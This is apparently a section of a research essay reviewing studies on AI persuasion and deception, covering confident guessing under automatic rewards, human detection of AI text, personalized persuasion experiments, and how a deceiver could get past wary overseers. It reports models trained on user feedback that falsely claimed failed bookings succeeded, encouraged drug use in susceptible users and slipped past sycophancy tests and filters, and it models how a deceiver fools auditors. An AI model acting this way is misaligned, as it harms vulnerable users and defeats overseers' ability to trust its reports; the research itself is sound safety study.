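The same incentive exists when an automatic checker supplies the training reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) explains that this reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. It proposes reinforced hesitation, which penalizes wrong answers and lets the model decline to answer.

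This explains confident guessing better than it explains a confident manner. A checker that grades only the final answer gives the same mark to "Paris" and "I think it's Paris", so it discourages blank answers but doesn't penalize hedges. The preference against hedges that Fein and colleagues measured can explain the confident manner. A model trained on both kinds of feedback learns to guess when it doesn't know and to state the guess without hedging. The guessing would arise even if the developer never showed an answer to a person.

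Unlike human raters, checkers don't reward a wrong answer for sounding confident, at least in arithmetic or in code with thorough tests, so all the reward goes to quality. Training with them makes models more accurate, but the remaining errors come without a warning.

### Text tuned to what people think sounds human

An optimizer can learn a cue even if it is uninformative. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked people to decide whether self-descriptions written for job, dating and home-rental profiles came from a person or a language model. Across six experiments, 4,600 people judged 7,600 profiles. In the three main experiments, participants were right only 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Paying them for accuracy or giving them immediate feedback made no real difference, and no demographic group did better than the others.

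The judges' accuracy was close to chance, but they tended to make the same mistakes. They took mentions of family and the use of "I" as signs of a human writer, although these were about equally common in both kinds of profile. They took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, although people had used them more. Grammatical errors made judges slightly more likely to suspect AI, but the profiles with errors were more often human. Some of their cues, such as nonsense and repetition, were sound, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that a judge who relied only on the sound cues would have been right almost 59 per cent of the time.

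Jakesch and colleagues then trained programs to predict from the text alone whether a judge would call a profile human. The programs had no information about the judge and were right only about 58 per cent of the time. They used the programs to pick out the AI-written profiles that should seem most human, and showed these to new participants.

| Kind of profile | Share that participants judged to be human |
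|---|---|
| Written by a person | 51.7% |
| Written by AI, not selected | 51.6% |
| Written by AI, selected to seem human | 65.7% |

The selected profiles seemed more human than the real ones. The language models dated from 2022 or earlier, and both AI writing style and people's ideas about it have probably changed since. But the method doesn't depend on any particular cue, since anyone could collect new judgments and retrain the programs.

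The experiment also shows that the counter-argument needs only a weaker version of its second premise, that people read cues much alike. The judges' agreement was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A slight tendency that people share is of little use for predicting what any one of them will decide, but an optimizer can still exploit it by choosing, from a large number of texts, the few that benefit from it most.

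## How much knowing the individual adds

The profiles that Jakesch and colleagues selected to seem human still failed to convince about a third of the people who judged them. An optimizer that could identify those people in advance could have shown them something else. If fitting a message to information about its recipient (personalization) makes a large difference, a deceiver who relies on a generic display is much less effective than they could be.

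### What tailoring is worth

Let $p_i(m)$ be the chance that person $i$ accepts message $m$. A deceiver who knows everybody can send each person the message most likely to work on them, while one who knows nobody has to choose a single message for all. The value of knowing the individual is the gap between their average success rates:

$$V = \underset{i}{\mathrm{avg}}\Big[\max_m\, p_i(m)\Big] \;-\; \max_m\Big[\underset{i}{\mathrm{avg}}\; p_i(m)\Big]$$

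Suppose that 80 per cent of people accept message A with a probability of 0.6 and message B with a probability of 0.4. The other 20 per cent accept A with a probability of 0.3 and B with a probability of 0.5. Sending A to everyone succeeds 54 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3), and sending B to everyone succeeds 42 per cent of the time. Sending B to the minority and A to the rest succeeds 58 per cent of the time. Knowing which group each person belongs to therefore adds four percentage points, because A was already the right choice for most people.

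Tailoring helps much more when people are evenly split over which message works better on them. If half accept message A with probability 0.6 and message B with probability 0.3, and the other half the reverse, sending either message to everyone succeeds 45 per cent of the time. Tailoring raises this to 60 per cent, a third more successes.

$V$ depends on whether people differ in which message works best on them, not on how gullible they are. If half the population accepts A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.7, and the other half accepts A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.1, A is the best message for everyone and $V$ is zero, although the first half is far easier to fool. Research on lie detection suggests that people's judgments of strangers differ mostly in how gullible they are. Content checks can change which message works best on a person, because the story about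 Steve's visits to New York fails only with people who saw him in Boston.

Deceivers also have to guess which group each person belongs to. In the 80–20 example, a deceiver who guesses correctly with probability $q$ and acts on every guess has a success rate of $0.38 + 0.2q$. This beats the 0.54 he would get by sending A to everyone only when $q$ is above 0.8, so guessing right three times in four would leave him slightly worse off. In the even split, any guess better than a coin toss helps. So where one message already suits most people, acting on a rough idea of the individual can lower the deceiver's success rate.

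### Persuading people about politics

The largest experiment on this question is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In it, 76,977 UK adults talked for an average of about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

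Some of the models received information about the participant, which in the simplest version was her initial rating and written explanation of it. Later versions added nine more details, including her age, education, party and trust in AI. The researchers tried putting this information in the model's instructions, training the model on personalized conversations, and using it to choose between possible replies.

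Hackenburg and colleagues report, in the version accepted by *Science*, that conversations without personalization moved opinion by 8.5 points. Personalization added 0.43 points on average (uncertainty range 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than one point.

The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, they picked the highest-scoring of at least 12 possible replies. This added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3 in two open-weight models. The smaller model rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

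Comparing 2.32 points with 0.43 makes personalization look worse than it should, though. In commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8, close to what personalization added across the whole study. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which would leave the reward model less variation to select from.

The reward model also used information about the individual, since it scored each reply based on the dialogue so far. Its choice could therefore depend on the objection the participant had just raised. The 0.43 points measure what a personal profile adds to what participants reveal in the conversation, so the total value of knowing the individual could be larger.

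Comparing conversations with fixed messages, which can't respond to the reader, gives some idea of how much responding to the individual adds. A fixed 200-word message moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved opinion by a further 2.94 and 3.60 points, so the fixed message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The remaining third can't all be due to the model's responding to the individual, since the conversations also took longer and gave the model more room for argument.

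### Why a barrage of facts is not a pure trust cue

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The most effective was to present a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend on attending to the listener did worse than the plain instruction. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the person's views before arguing, and in moral reframing, it connects the position to the person's values.

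The researchers counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could test. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The reward model worked partly by increasing the number of claims. In the open-weight models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell further in a March 2025 version of GPT-4o when it was instructed to use facts, with 62 per cent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions.

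Some participants probably changed their minds because they learned something. They could compare the claims with what they already knew, and 81 per cent of the claims across the study were accurate. But few people can check a stream of statistics during a nine-minute conversation, so the number of claims may also have persuaded them by making the speaker seem knowledgeable. The experiment can't separate these two effects, so it doesn't prove that apparent expertise persuades people even when the speaker lacks real knowledge.

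In an extra condition, the researchers told one of the open-weight models to make information up. It made more inaccurate claims than it did when told simply to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of the pressure to produce more claims, rather than what persuaded people. That is hardly reassuring, because participants would have had to notice the false claims among the true ones to be any safer.

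### Experiments that supply personal data

Other researchers have compared personalized and generic messages more directly, with mixed results. In an earlier study, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg worked with Helen Margetts and found no benefit from personalization. Political messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's demographic attributes persuaded them no better than its untargeted messages, though both kinds worked. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a policy may be one that appeals broadly. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have had a poor idea of what narrow demographic groups believe, which would make it like the deceiver who guesses badly.

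*Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) agrees with critics that the earlier study, which found no advantage from personalization, doesn't show that personalization can't work. The study tested one model and one way of prompting it, and the reply says later experiments might find an advantage.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate propositions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

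GPT-4 with this information did best. Compared with debates between two people without personal data, it raised the odds of the participant agreeing more with the opposing side by 81 per cent. That made it the more persuasive opponent 64 per cent of the time, leaving out ties. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 22 per cent, which could easily be chance. People who saw the information did no better than people who didn't, so having personal data doesn't mean a debater can use it.

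Salvi and colleagues originally reported a statistically significant gap between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it, but *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The estimated odds are still 49 per cent higher when GPT-4 had the data, but the margin of error runs from 3 per cent lower to 128 per cent higher, so the experiment is consistent with no benefit and also with a very large one. It had only 150 debates for each type of opponent, far too few to detect a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

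Donations are a more practical measure than opinions because people have to give something up. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants read six short social media posts from cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of reader.

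In the first study, with 658 people, personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, personalized posts received 13.7 per cent of the bonus on average, and generic posts received 11.1 per cent. The GPT-4.5 posts were the same in both studies, so the change came from the new participants, the new human-written posts or chance.

Caffier and colleagues also found that a wrong guess about the reader can make a post less persuasive than a generic one. In the second study, participants rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts at 4.94 out of 7 when the posts were generic, 4.93 when they suited the reader and 4.55 when they suited someone else. Mismatched posts written by people showed no such drop, perhaps because people tailored their posts less heavily. A deceiver risks more than a lower rating, because a message plainly meant for another kind of person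 may prompt the reader to ask who sent it and why.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used more personal information than age or politics. Its 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size, at first without their knowledge. Before they knew about the sensing, participants rated the model's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with the measurements and 2.33 without. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved towards the model's position in 53 per cent of conversations with sensing and 26 per cent of those without.

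These differences are striking for so small a study, but the measurements may not have caused them. The model that received the measurements was also instructed to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone. It asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68 per cent of its replies compared with 92 per cent otherwise. A chatbot that made more statements and asked fewer questions with everyone might have done just as well. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the change in style explains the result, and they did not test whether the model read anyone's emotions correctly.

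Reviews of research on AI persuasion don't yet settle how much knowing the individual adds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between language models and human persuaders and found almost no difference overall. Only one of the 12 involved personalization, and it came from Salvi and colleagues' debates.

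Advertising research offers a looser comparison. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found that people preferred AI-written advertisements to human ones only 51 per cent of the time when both were tailored to the reader's personality. The figure was 59 per cent when the advertisements used appeals meant for everyone, such as authority or popularity. The two studies used different advertisements, so they show that generic appeals can work well, but not that they work better than tailored ones.

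Most of these experiments are also brief. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek advice from a language model daily for five days. Several changes in how people related to the AI came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the model was personalized. But personalization affected people's attitudes and behaviour in seeking advice and sharing information. That could matter over longer periods, since a model could later use what people share to persuade them.

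### A target that ignores everything but information

Unlike these studies, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, control what the target knows, using a game in which generic appeals can't work. They then replace this strict target with people to see how much a persuader still needs to know about them.

In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. Two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal. The other two would lead it to choose a different one, so telling the target everything fails. The persuader has to find out what this particular target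 knows and values, and then reveal only the two facts that favour its proposal.

A persuader who reveals facts at random rarely succeeds. After $n$ random draws, with repeats allowed, the chance of having revealed both helpful facts and neither of the harmful ones is

$$P = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^{n}\left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{n} + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^{n}\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts. The bracket is the chance of drawing both helpful facts when every draw comes from the remaining seven. The product peaks at 7.5 per cent, with six draws.

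In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and always chose the option that best fit its values and the facts it had. The persuaders were 124 people and o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The persuader could see the target's knowledge and values in some games and had to ask about them in others.

In the second experiment, people replaced the program as targets. They were given values to act on and a bonus for choosing accordingly. In the third, the targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

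| Target | o3, target's mind hidden | People, target's mind hidden | o3, target's mind visible | People, target's mind visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out for itself what the target knew. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders (4.7 against 6.1 per game) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). The tracking argument predicts this result, because a target that checks only content, and does so perfectly, can be persuaded only by someone who knows what it believes.

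o3 persuaded human targets about half the time, even though it hardly tried to find out what they thought. In the second experiment, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game when it could not see the target's knowledge and values. Moore and colleagues calculated that the rational program, given the facts revealed in each of those games, would have been persuaded in 2 per cent of them. The figure for human persuaders was also 2 per cent. So nearly all the successes with human targets depended on something other than revealing the right facts.

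People may have been easier to persuade than the program for several reasons. When two proposals were equally good for them, they could go along with the persuader, whereas the program kept its original choice. They also volunteered what they wanted, for example by asking which option would bring the most environmental benefit, and this partly made up for o3's failure to ask. Some persuasion also targeted people's values. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, a fairly general argument that requires no knowledge of the listener.

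Persuasion in this game usually didn't involve deception. Given the values assigned to them, human targets almost never ended up with a worse choice than the program would have made, and in 19 per cent of games they did better. The experiment shows that a model can persuade people without inquiring much into their minds, but it is weaker evidence that a model could get a harmful falsehood past them this way. The samples were also small after the researchers excluded incomplete games and those where the target's first choice didn't fit their assigned values. So o3's lead over human persuaders in the second and third experiments, when the target's mind was hidden, could be chance.

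The visible-mind columns are the best evidence for personalization. Seeing what the program knew and valued raised o3 from 6 to 65 per cent. With people acting on their own values, the same information raised it from 43 to 94 per cent. The second comparison rests on 23 games and 18 games, and is not statistically reliable under looser rules for excluding games. Even so, it suggests a far larger benefit than the 0.43 points in the political conversations.

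The formula for $V$ suggests how both studies could be right. Moore and colleagues designed their game so that the best facts to reveal depended on the target and the wrong ones would backfire. Hackenburg and colleagues tested arguments about public policy, where more facts tended to be better for nearly everyone. Personal information is most valuable in situations like the game, where a persuader has to withhold something that this particular listener would act on. This often happens when the persuader is lying to someone who knows part of the truth.

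### When training learns to single people out

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided whether the model would receive personal information and told it to use that information. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training can teach a model to pick out individuals without any such instruction. They started with a small model that its developers had already trained to avoid harm. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process.

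In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed, but none of the users could see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip. These tricks are generic because they work on anyone who can't see what the tool did, just as the robot's hand fooled anyone watching from that camera.

In another setting, users treated the model as a therapist and said they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice. A minority, as few as 2 per cent, rewarded encouragement, and their background information suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist. After training, the model encouraged the harmful behaviour in these users and gave everyone else ordinary advice. It learned to target them whatever the exact clue was, even when the background did not mention gullibility.

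Singling out a small group of susceptible users raises average approval only slightly. Suppose that 98 per cent of users approve of good advice 80 per cent of the time and of harmful encouragement 10 per cent of the time, while the other 2 per cent approve of good advice 20 per cent of the time and of harmful encouragement 90 per cent of the time. Giving everyone good advice wins approval 78.8 per cent of the time. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises this to 80.2 per cent. Telling users apart adds just 1.4 percentage points overall, but approval in the susceptible group rises from 20 to 90 per cent. Training will still favour this behaviour if it can find it, because treating the susceptible users differently doesn't lower approval among the rest.

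This complicates the counter-argument's fourth premise. Feedback pooled over many people can teach an optimizer which cues work on everyone, but it can also teach a rule that treats people differently according to what they reveal, without anyone building a profile of any user. Sycophancy is a mild case. Whether such a rule amounts to a model of the individual is discussed later.

Williams and colleagues point out that it matters who gives the feedback. A model trained on the judgments of paid raters, whom it usually knows nothing about, can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. A model trained on users' own ratings may learn tricks suited to particular kinds of user, because the messages users write may show who they are. The same applies to raters who chat with the model themselves before judging it. A model that also remembers earlier conversations has more information about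 the person.

Singling people out also makes the problem harder to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, a model that had learned to target the 2 per cent scored about the same as before training, because hardly anything in the tests resembled the users it had learned to exploit. Mixing in safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

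Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to steering users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

All of these users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the clues to their susceptibility into the text. Real people may be harder to read, and susceptible users may not share any obvious trait. But a long chat history contains far more information than a line or two of background. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned the same thing.

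### One wary person

A generic display of trustworthiness can have a high average success rate and still nearly always fail with the person a deceiver most needs to convince. Suppose 90 per cent of people accept the display 60 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent are wary and accept it 5 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 54.5 per cent. But a company choosing an auditor will look for someone who is hard to fool, and if it picks one of the wary people, the deceiver's chance of success falls to 5 per cent.

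Now suppose that a lie tailored to what a wary person knows would have a 0.3 probability of deceiving her. Using such lies on all the wary people would raise the average success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, so an experiment on the general public would show little benefit from personalization. Yet personalization would make deceiving the auditor six times as likely to succeed. Small gains from personalization in experiments on the public therefore don't show what a deceiver needs against a careful overseer.

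An average success rate also doesn't show whether the same people resist every time. Suppose a display works 60 per cent of the time, and a deceiver needs one overseer to approve five false claims in a row. If everyone has an independent 60 per cent chance of accepting each claim, all five get through about 8 per cent of the time. If instead 60 per cent of people accept anything that is well presented and the rest accept nothing, all five get through 60 per cent of the time, but the display never works on a sceptical overseer, however often the deceiver tries.

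The existing experiments provide little evidence about which of these is closer to the truth. In the headset study, 44 of the 93 scorable conversations left the participant's opinion unchanged, and 12 moved it away from the model's position. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who initially disagreed with a position moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for everyone, so persuasion wasn't limited to people who already half agreed. But those who disagreed had further to move, and disagreeing with a policy is different from suspecting the speaker. Participants in these studies were mostly paid volunteers with little at stake. The closest to an ideally wary target is Moore's rational program, which o3 almost never persuaded when it couldn't see what the program knew.

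A deceiver's chances improve again if there are many overseers and a refusal has no consequences. If ten wary people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of accepting the generic display, the chance that at least one accepts it is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent. If one approval is enough, an optimizer that can keep asking may do better by trying the same display on all ten than by learning what any one of them knows. If they share their refusals, or if the first refusal triggers an investigation, the optimizer's chance falls back to about 5 per cent.

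## What generic cues do not get past

The wary people in those examples made up a tenth of the population. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors on *Epistemic Vigilance*, thinks most people are wary, at least about things that matter to them, and argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. If he is right, sounding confident and fluent should do a deceiver little good, because it gives people no reason to drop what they already believe.

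### Why Mercier thinks people are hard to mislead

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, Mercier describes how wary listeners gradually became more open to information from others. People often picture the reverse, an arms race in which gullible listeners became suspicious. Chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another, and they generally ignore a person who points to help them find something. Humans take in far more information from each other than any other ape does, and they can do so safely because they check it.

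On this view, someone who is too tired or distracted to check a message should keep her old beliefs. Mercier's main example is the Korean War, when captors starved and beat prisoners, stopped them sleeping and made them read Mao for hours. Very few prisoners even claimed to have converted. Distracted participants in Gilbert's experiments did remember false statements about Hopi words as true, but they had no earlier beliefs about those words to keep.

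The most basic defence is the content check, which Mercier calls plausibility checking. If someone tells you there is an elephant in your garden, you compare the claim with what you know about elephants and gardens. Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?* quotes his example of a small child, who will be highly suspicious if you say you are 200 years old.

A message that fails this check can still succeed if the speaker has a good argument. In experiments with short logic puzzles, people who feel sure of a wrong answer tend to change their minds when someone explains the right one. Trust in the speaker can also be enough, and it depends on the speaker's competence and interests. You would normally believe your brother, but not when he advises you to fold in a poker game against him. Without arguments or special trust, people change their minds less. When they learn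 someone else's estimate of the length of the Nile, they move their own about a third of the way towards it. They move further if the other person can explain how she knows.

Mass persuasion usually offers people neither arguments nor reasons to trust the source. A passenger who sees an advertisement on the underground knows little about the advertiser's competence, suspects its motives and reads no argument longer than a slogan. The University of New England's *Not Born Yesterday*, which announces a talk by Mercier, lists failed attempts at mass persuasion, from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns. Mercier thinks demagogues succeed mostly by sensing what a crowd already wants to hear. He also thinks people more often go wrong by rejecting true information than by accepting false information, since people who refuse vaccines have usually heard the case for them.

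This evidence is about changing people's minds, which a deceiver doesn't always need to do. An optimizer that seeks approval can tell people what they already think, as sycophantic models and the demagogues Mercier describes do. Arguments can also mislead. The conversations in Hackenburg's experiment changed people's opinions even though about a fifth of the models' checkable claims were inaccurate.

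### When people have nothing to check against

Mercier begins his book by describing how someone cheated him. A respectable-looking man said he was a doctor at the local hospital, had lost his wallet and needed twenty euros for a taxi. He gave Mercier a business card and promised that his secretary would send the money back. Mercier paid, then found that neither the doctor nor the secretary existed.

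Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* compares this with Mercier's account of Samuel Thompson, the first person to be called a con man. Around 1850, in New York and Philadelphia, Thompson greeted strangers as if they were old acquaintances and complained that nobody trusted anyone any more. Then he bet that they wouldn't trust him with their watches. Some handed them over and never saw them again.

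Both men looked respectable and had a script that would do for almost any passer-by. Their victims had no record of them to check and knew nothing that contradicted the story, since nobody knows every doctor in a hospital. Mercier explains that the victims may not have fully trusted the men but were afraid to make a scene by calling a gentleman a liar to his face. Their vigilance may therefore have been better than it looks, but a swindler can still get what he wants without being fully believed.

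The reviewer agrees with Mercier that people aren't especially gullible, but thinks he underrates how often deception works. People more readily believe someone who signals knowledge or status, and vigilance may have led deceivers to put on more elaborate performances. The reviewer's example is shamans, who compete to convince others that they can influence events nobody controls.

Some errors stay hidden even after people act on them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mercier uses this to explain the appeal of useless medical treatments. Holy water won't fix a broken computer, but a person with a cold will recover after being sprinkled with it, because colds go away on their own. A chatbot user who asks about a minor illness will probably recover whatever the answer was, and may credit the advice.

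Mercier also accepts that people often fail to notice when several speakers are repeating a single source. Suppose that three friends give the same answer to a yes-or-no question on which you have no view, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If they worked it out independently, the chance that they are right is over 98 per cent, because all three are much less likely to be wrong than right. If they all asked the same chatbot, which is right 80 per cent of the time, the chance is still 80 per cent. When one source gives thousands of people the same false answer, they can therefore seem to have confirmed it independently.

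Mercier doesn't expect AI to make misinformation much worse, though he says language models are not his field. He argues that extra articles will change little because people's attention is limited, and that a source which keeps misleading people will lose its audience because "they will get feedback". His point about attention applies better to propaganda than to a chatbot, since someone who has asked a question will usually read the answer. The main disagreement is about feedback, because the chatbot user with a cold never gets any.

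### A bouncing ball and three answers

Many people know enough about a claim to feel some doubt but not enough to refute it at once. Kubsch imagines a student who asks an AI model why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time, and gives three possible answers:

- **Heat:** hitting the floor squashes the ball, and part of its motion energy becomes heat and sound, which leaves less to carry it back up.
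- **Used up:** each bounce simply uses up some of the ball's energy.
- **Gravity:** by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, which dissipates a little of its kinetic energy.

The heat answer is right. A student who has learned that energy never disappears will reject the used-up answer almost immediately, because it doesn't explain where the energy went. The gravity answer is also wrong, but it takes more work to see why. Suppose a 100-gram ball falls from one metre and bounces back to 80 centimetres. It reaches the floor with about 0.98 joules of motion energy and leaves with about 0.78. Those 0.78 joules become gravitational potential energy as the ball rises and turn back into motion energy as it falls, so the ball must have lost the other 0.2 joules when it hit the floor.

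The student's quick check covers only the beliefs that the answer brings to mind. If these don't include what gravity does on the way down, she finds nothing that contradicts the answer or supports it. Kubsch thinks that being unable to tell whether a claim fits one's beliefs is a reason to examine it. The student should think further and, if she still can't tell, leave the question open and ask someone who can. But a confident presentation may lead her to accept the answer instead.

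A simple formula shows when this happens. Let $d$ be the doubt that the content check raises, $s$ the trust that the presentation earns, and $c$ the level at which checking seems worth the effort. The student examines the answer, or rejects it outright, only if

$$d - s > c$$

The table uses invented numbers, with $c = 0.3$.

| Answer | Doubt | Plain presentation ($s = 0.1$) | Confident presentation ($s = 0.4$) |
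|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Used up | 0.9 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Gravity | 0.5 | Examines | Accepts |

The presentation matters only for the gravity answer, which raises some doubt but not a lot. How much doubt an answer raises depends on what the student knows. Many people believe that energy gets used up. A student who believes this would accept the used-up answer however it was presented, and might even doubt the heat answer.

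Kubsch distinguishes a shared reflex from learned standards, and both affect $s$. Suppose the reflex to trust fluent, confident prose adds 0.3 to $s$ for everyone. A student who thinks real science sounds technical might add another 0.1 for "work-energy theorem", giving the 0.4 in the table. An experienced reader who distrusts unqualified certainty might subtract 0.2, leaving 0.1, so she would examine the gravity answer.

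People seem to automatically doubt claims that contradict what they know. Kubsch cites experiments in which such contradictions slowed people's reading, even when their task required them to ignore the contradiction. It is less clear what people do about these doubts, especially when the claim comes from a source they expect to be right.

### Doctors who receive wrong suggestions

The closest evidence comes from medicine, where the readers know a lot about the subject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions alongside conventional sources.

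Half of the physicians got the model's suggestions unaltered. For the others, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three physicians then scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The ranges show the margin of error.

| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
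| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect, because the second group also had three cases with good suggestions. If the second group did as well as the first on those, it chose the right diagnosis in only about 62 per cent of the cases with errors, since 76.1 is halfway between 61.7 and 90.5. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the second group never saw the errors. The effect on those who did was probably even larger.

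The trial can't show how much harm the errors did compared with having no AI, because both groups had access to ChatGPT and the correct suggestions may have helped the first group. It also doesn't separate the effect of ChatGPT's fluent prose from that of its reputation, or show whether the training helped. But the researchers misled trained doctors without tailoring the errors to what any of them knew. The doctors still got most of the cases with errors right, so their knowledge protected them considerably.

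Another experiment suggests that this protection grows with experience but is never complete. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, a supposed AI system suggested a category on the standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem reliable, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

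| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the image in front of them, so they didn't lack evidence. Fluent prose can't explain the result either, because each suggestion was only a category. The radiologists believed they were using a newly developed AI product, and its first ten suggestions were accurate, which gave them a reason to trust it. Mercier expects sensible people to rely on past accuracy, among other things. A deceiver can earn that trust by telling the truth for a while, without knowing anything about the person they plan to mislead.

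According to the review, the figures don't carry over directly to practice because the system was simulated. The system's suggestions were also wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, which may be a higher error rate than a real system would have.

### Whether a simple trick can last

A track record can also expose a deceiver, and one argument holds that generic tricks therefore can't work for long. Suppose two people play poker all evening, and one acts confident whenever his cards are bad. His opponent may fall for this once or twice, but then she connects his confidence with weak hands and stops folding. If he invents a new trick, she will soon learn that one too. He might instead rely on a feel for the game that is too complicated for her to work out. She will still notice that she is losing, and once she changes how she plays, his feel for her old habits is useless.

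A card player who bluffs by acting confident does better if he has a model of how his opponent thinks. He can use it to predict when she will see through his bluffing, and from then on act confident when his cards are good, to make her think he is bluffing. So if two people keep meeting and the target gets information the deceiver doesn't control, only a deceiver who models her can keep deceiving her.

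How quickly the target learns depends on how often she finds out whether a claim was true. Suppose a source always sounds sure but is right only half the time. The target starts out 90 per cent certain that its confidence is justified, meaning that it is right nine times in ten. She thinks that otherwise it is right half the time. Each error she sees divides the odds that the confidence is justified by five, and each right answer multiplies them by 1.8. On average, she needs to see about six outcomes before she thinks the confidence is probably unjustified. If she learns the truth about only one claim in ten, this takes about 60 claims.

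A source that is right nine times in ten would not normally lose a listener's trust, so a deceiver who rarely lies can keep the same manner for a long time.

Poker opponents don't reliably learn the truth either. When a bluff works, the opponent folds and usually doesn't see the cards, so she learns only about the bluffs she pays to call. People may also pay less often to find out the truth when the other side seems confident, as Sah's participants did.

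The argument also assumes a single, attentive target. A poker player with only one opponent loses a hand when a trick fails, but Thompson could try the next stranger, and a company with millions of chatbot users loses very little if one of them sees through it. If many do, average approval falls, and the company can train the model towards what works now. So a generic display has to change as people learn, but pooled feedback can guide those changes without a model of any individual.

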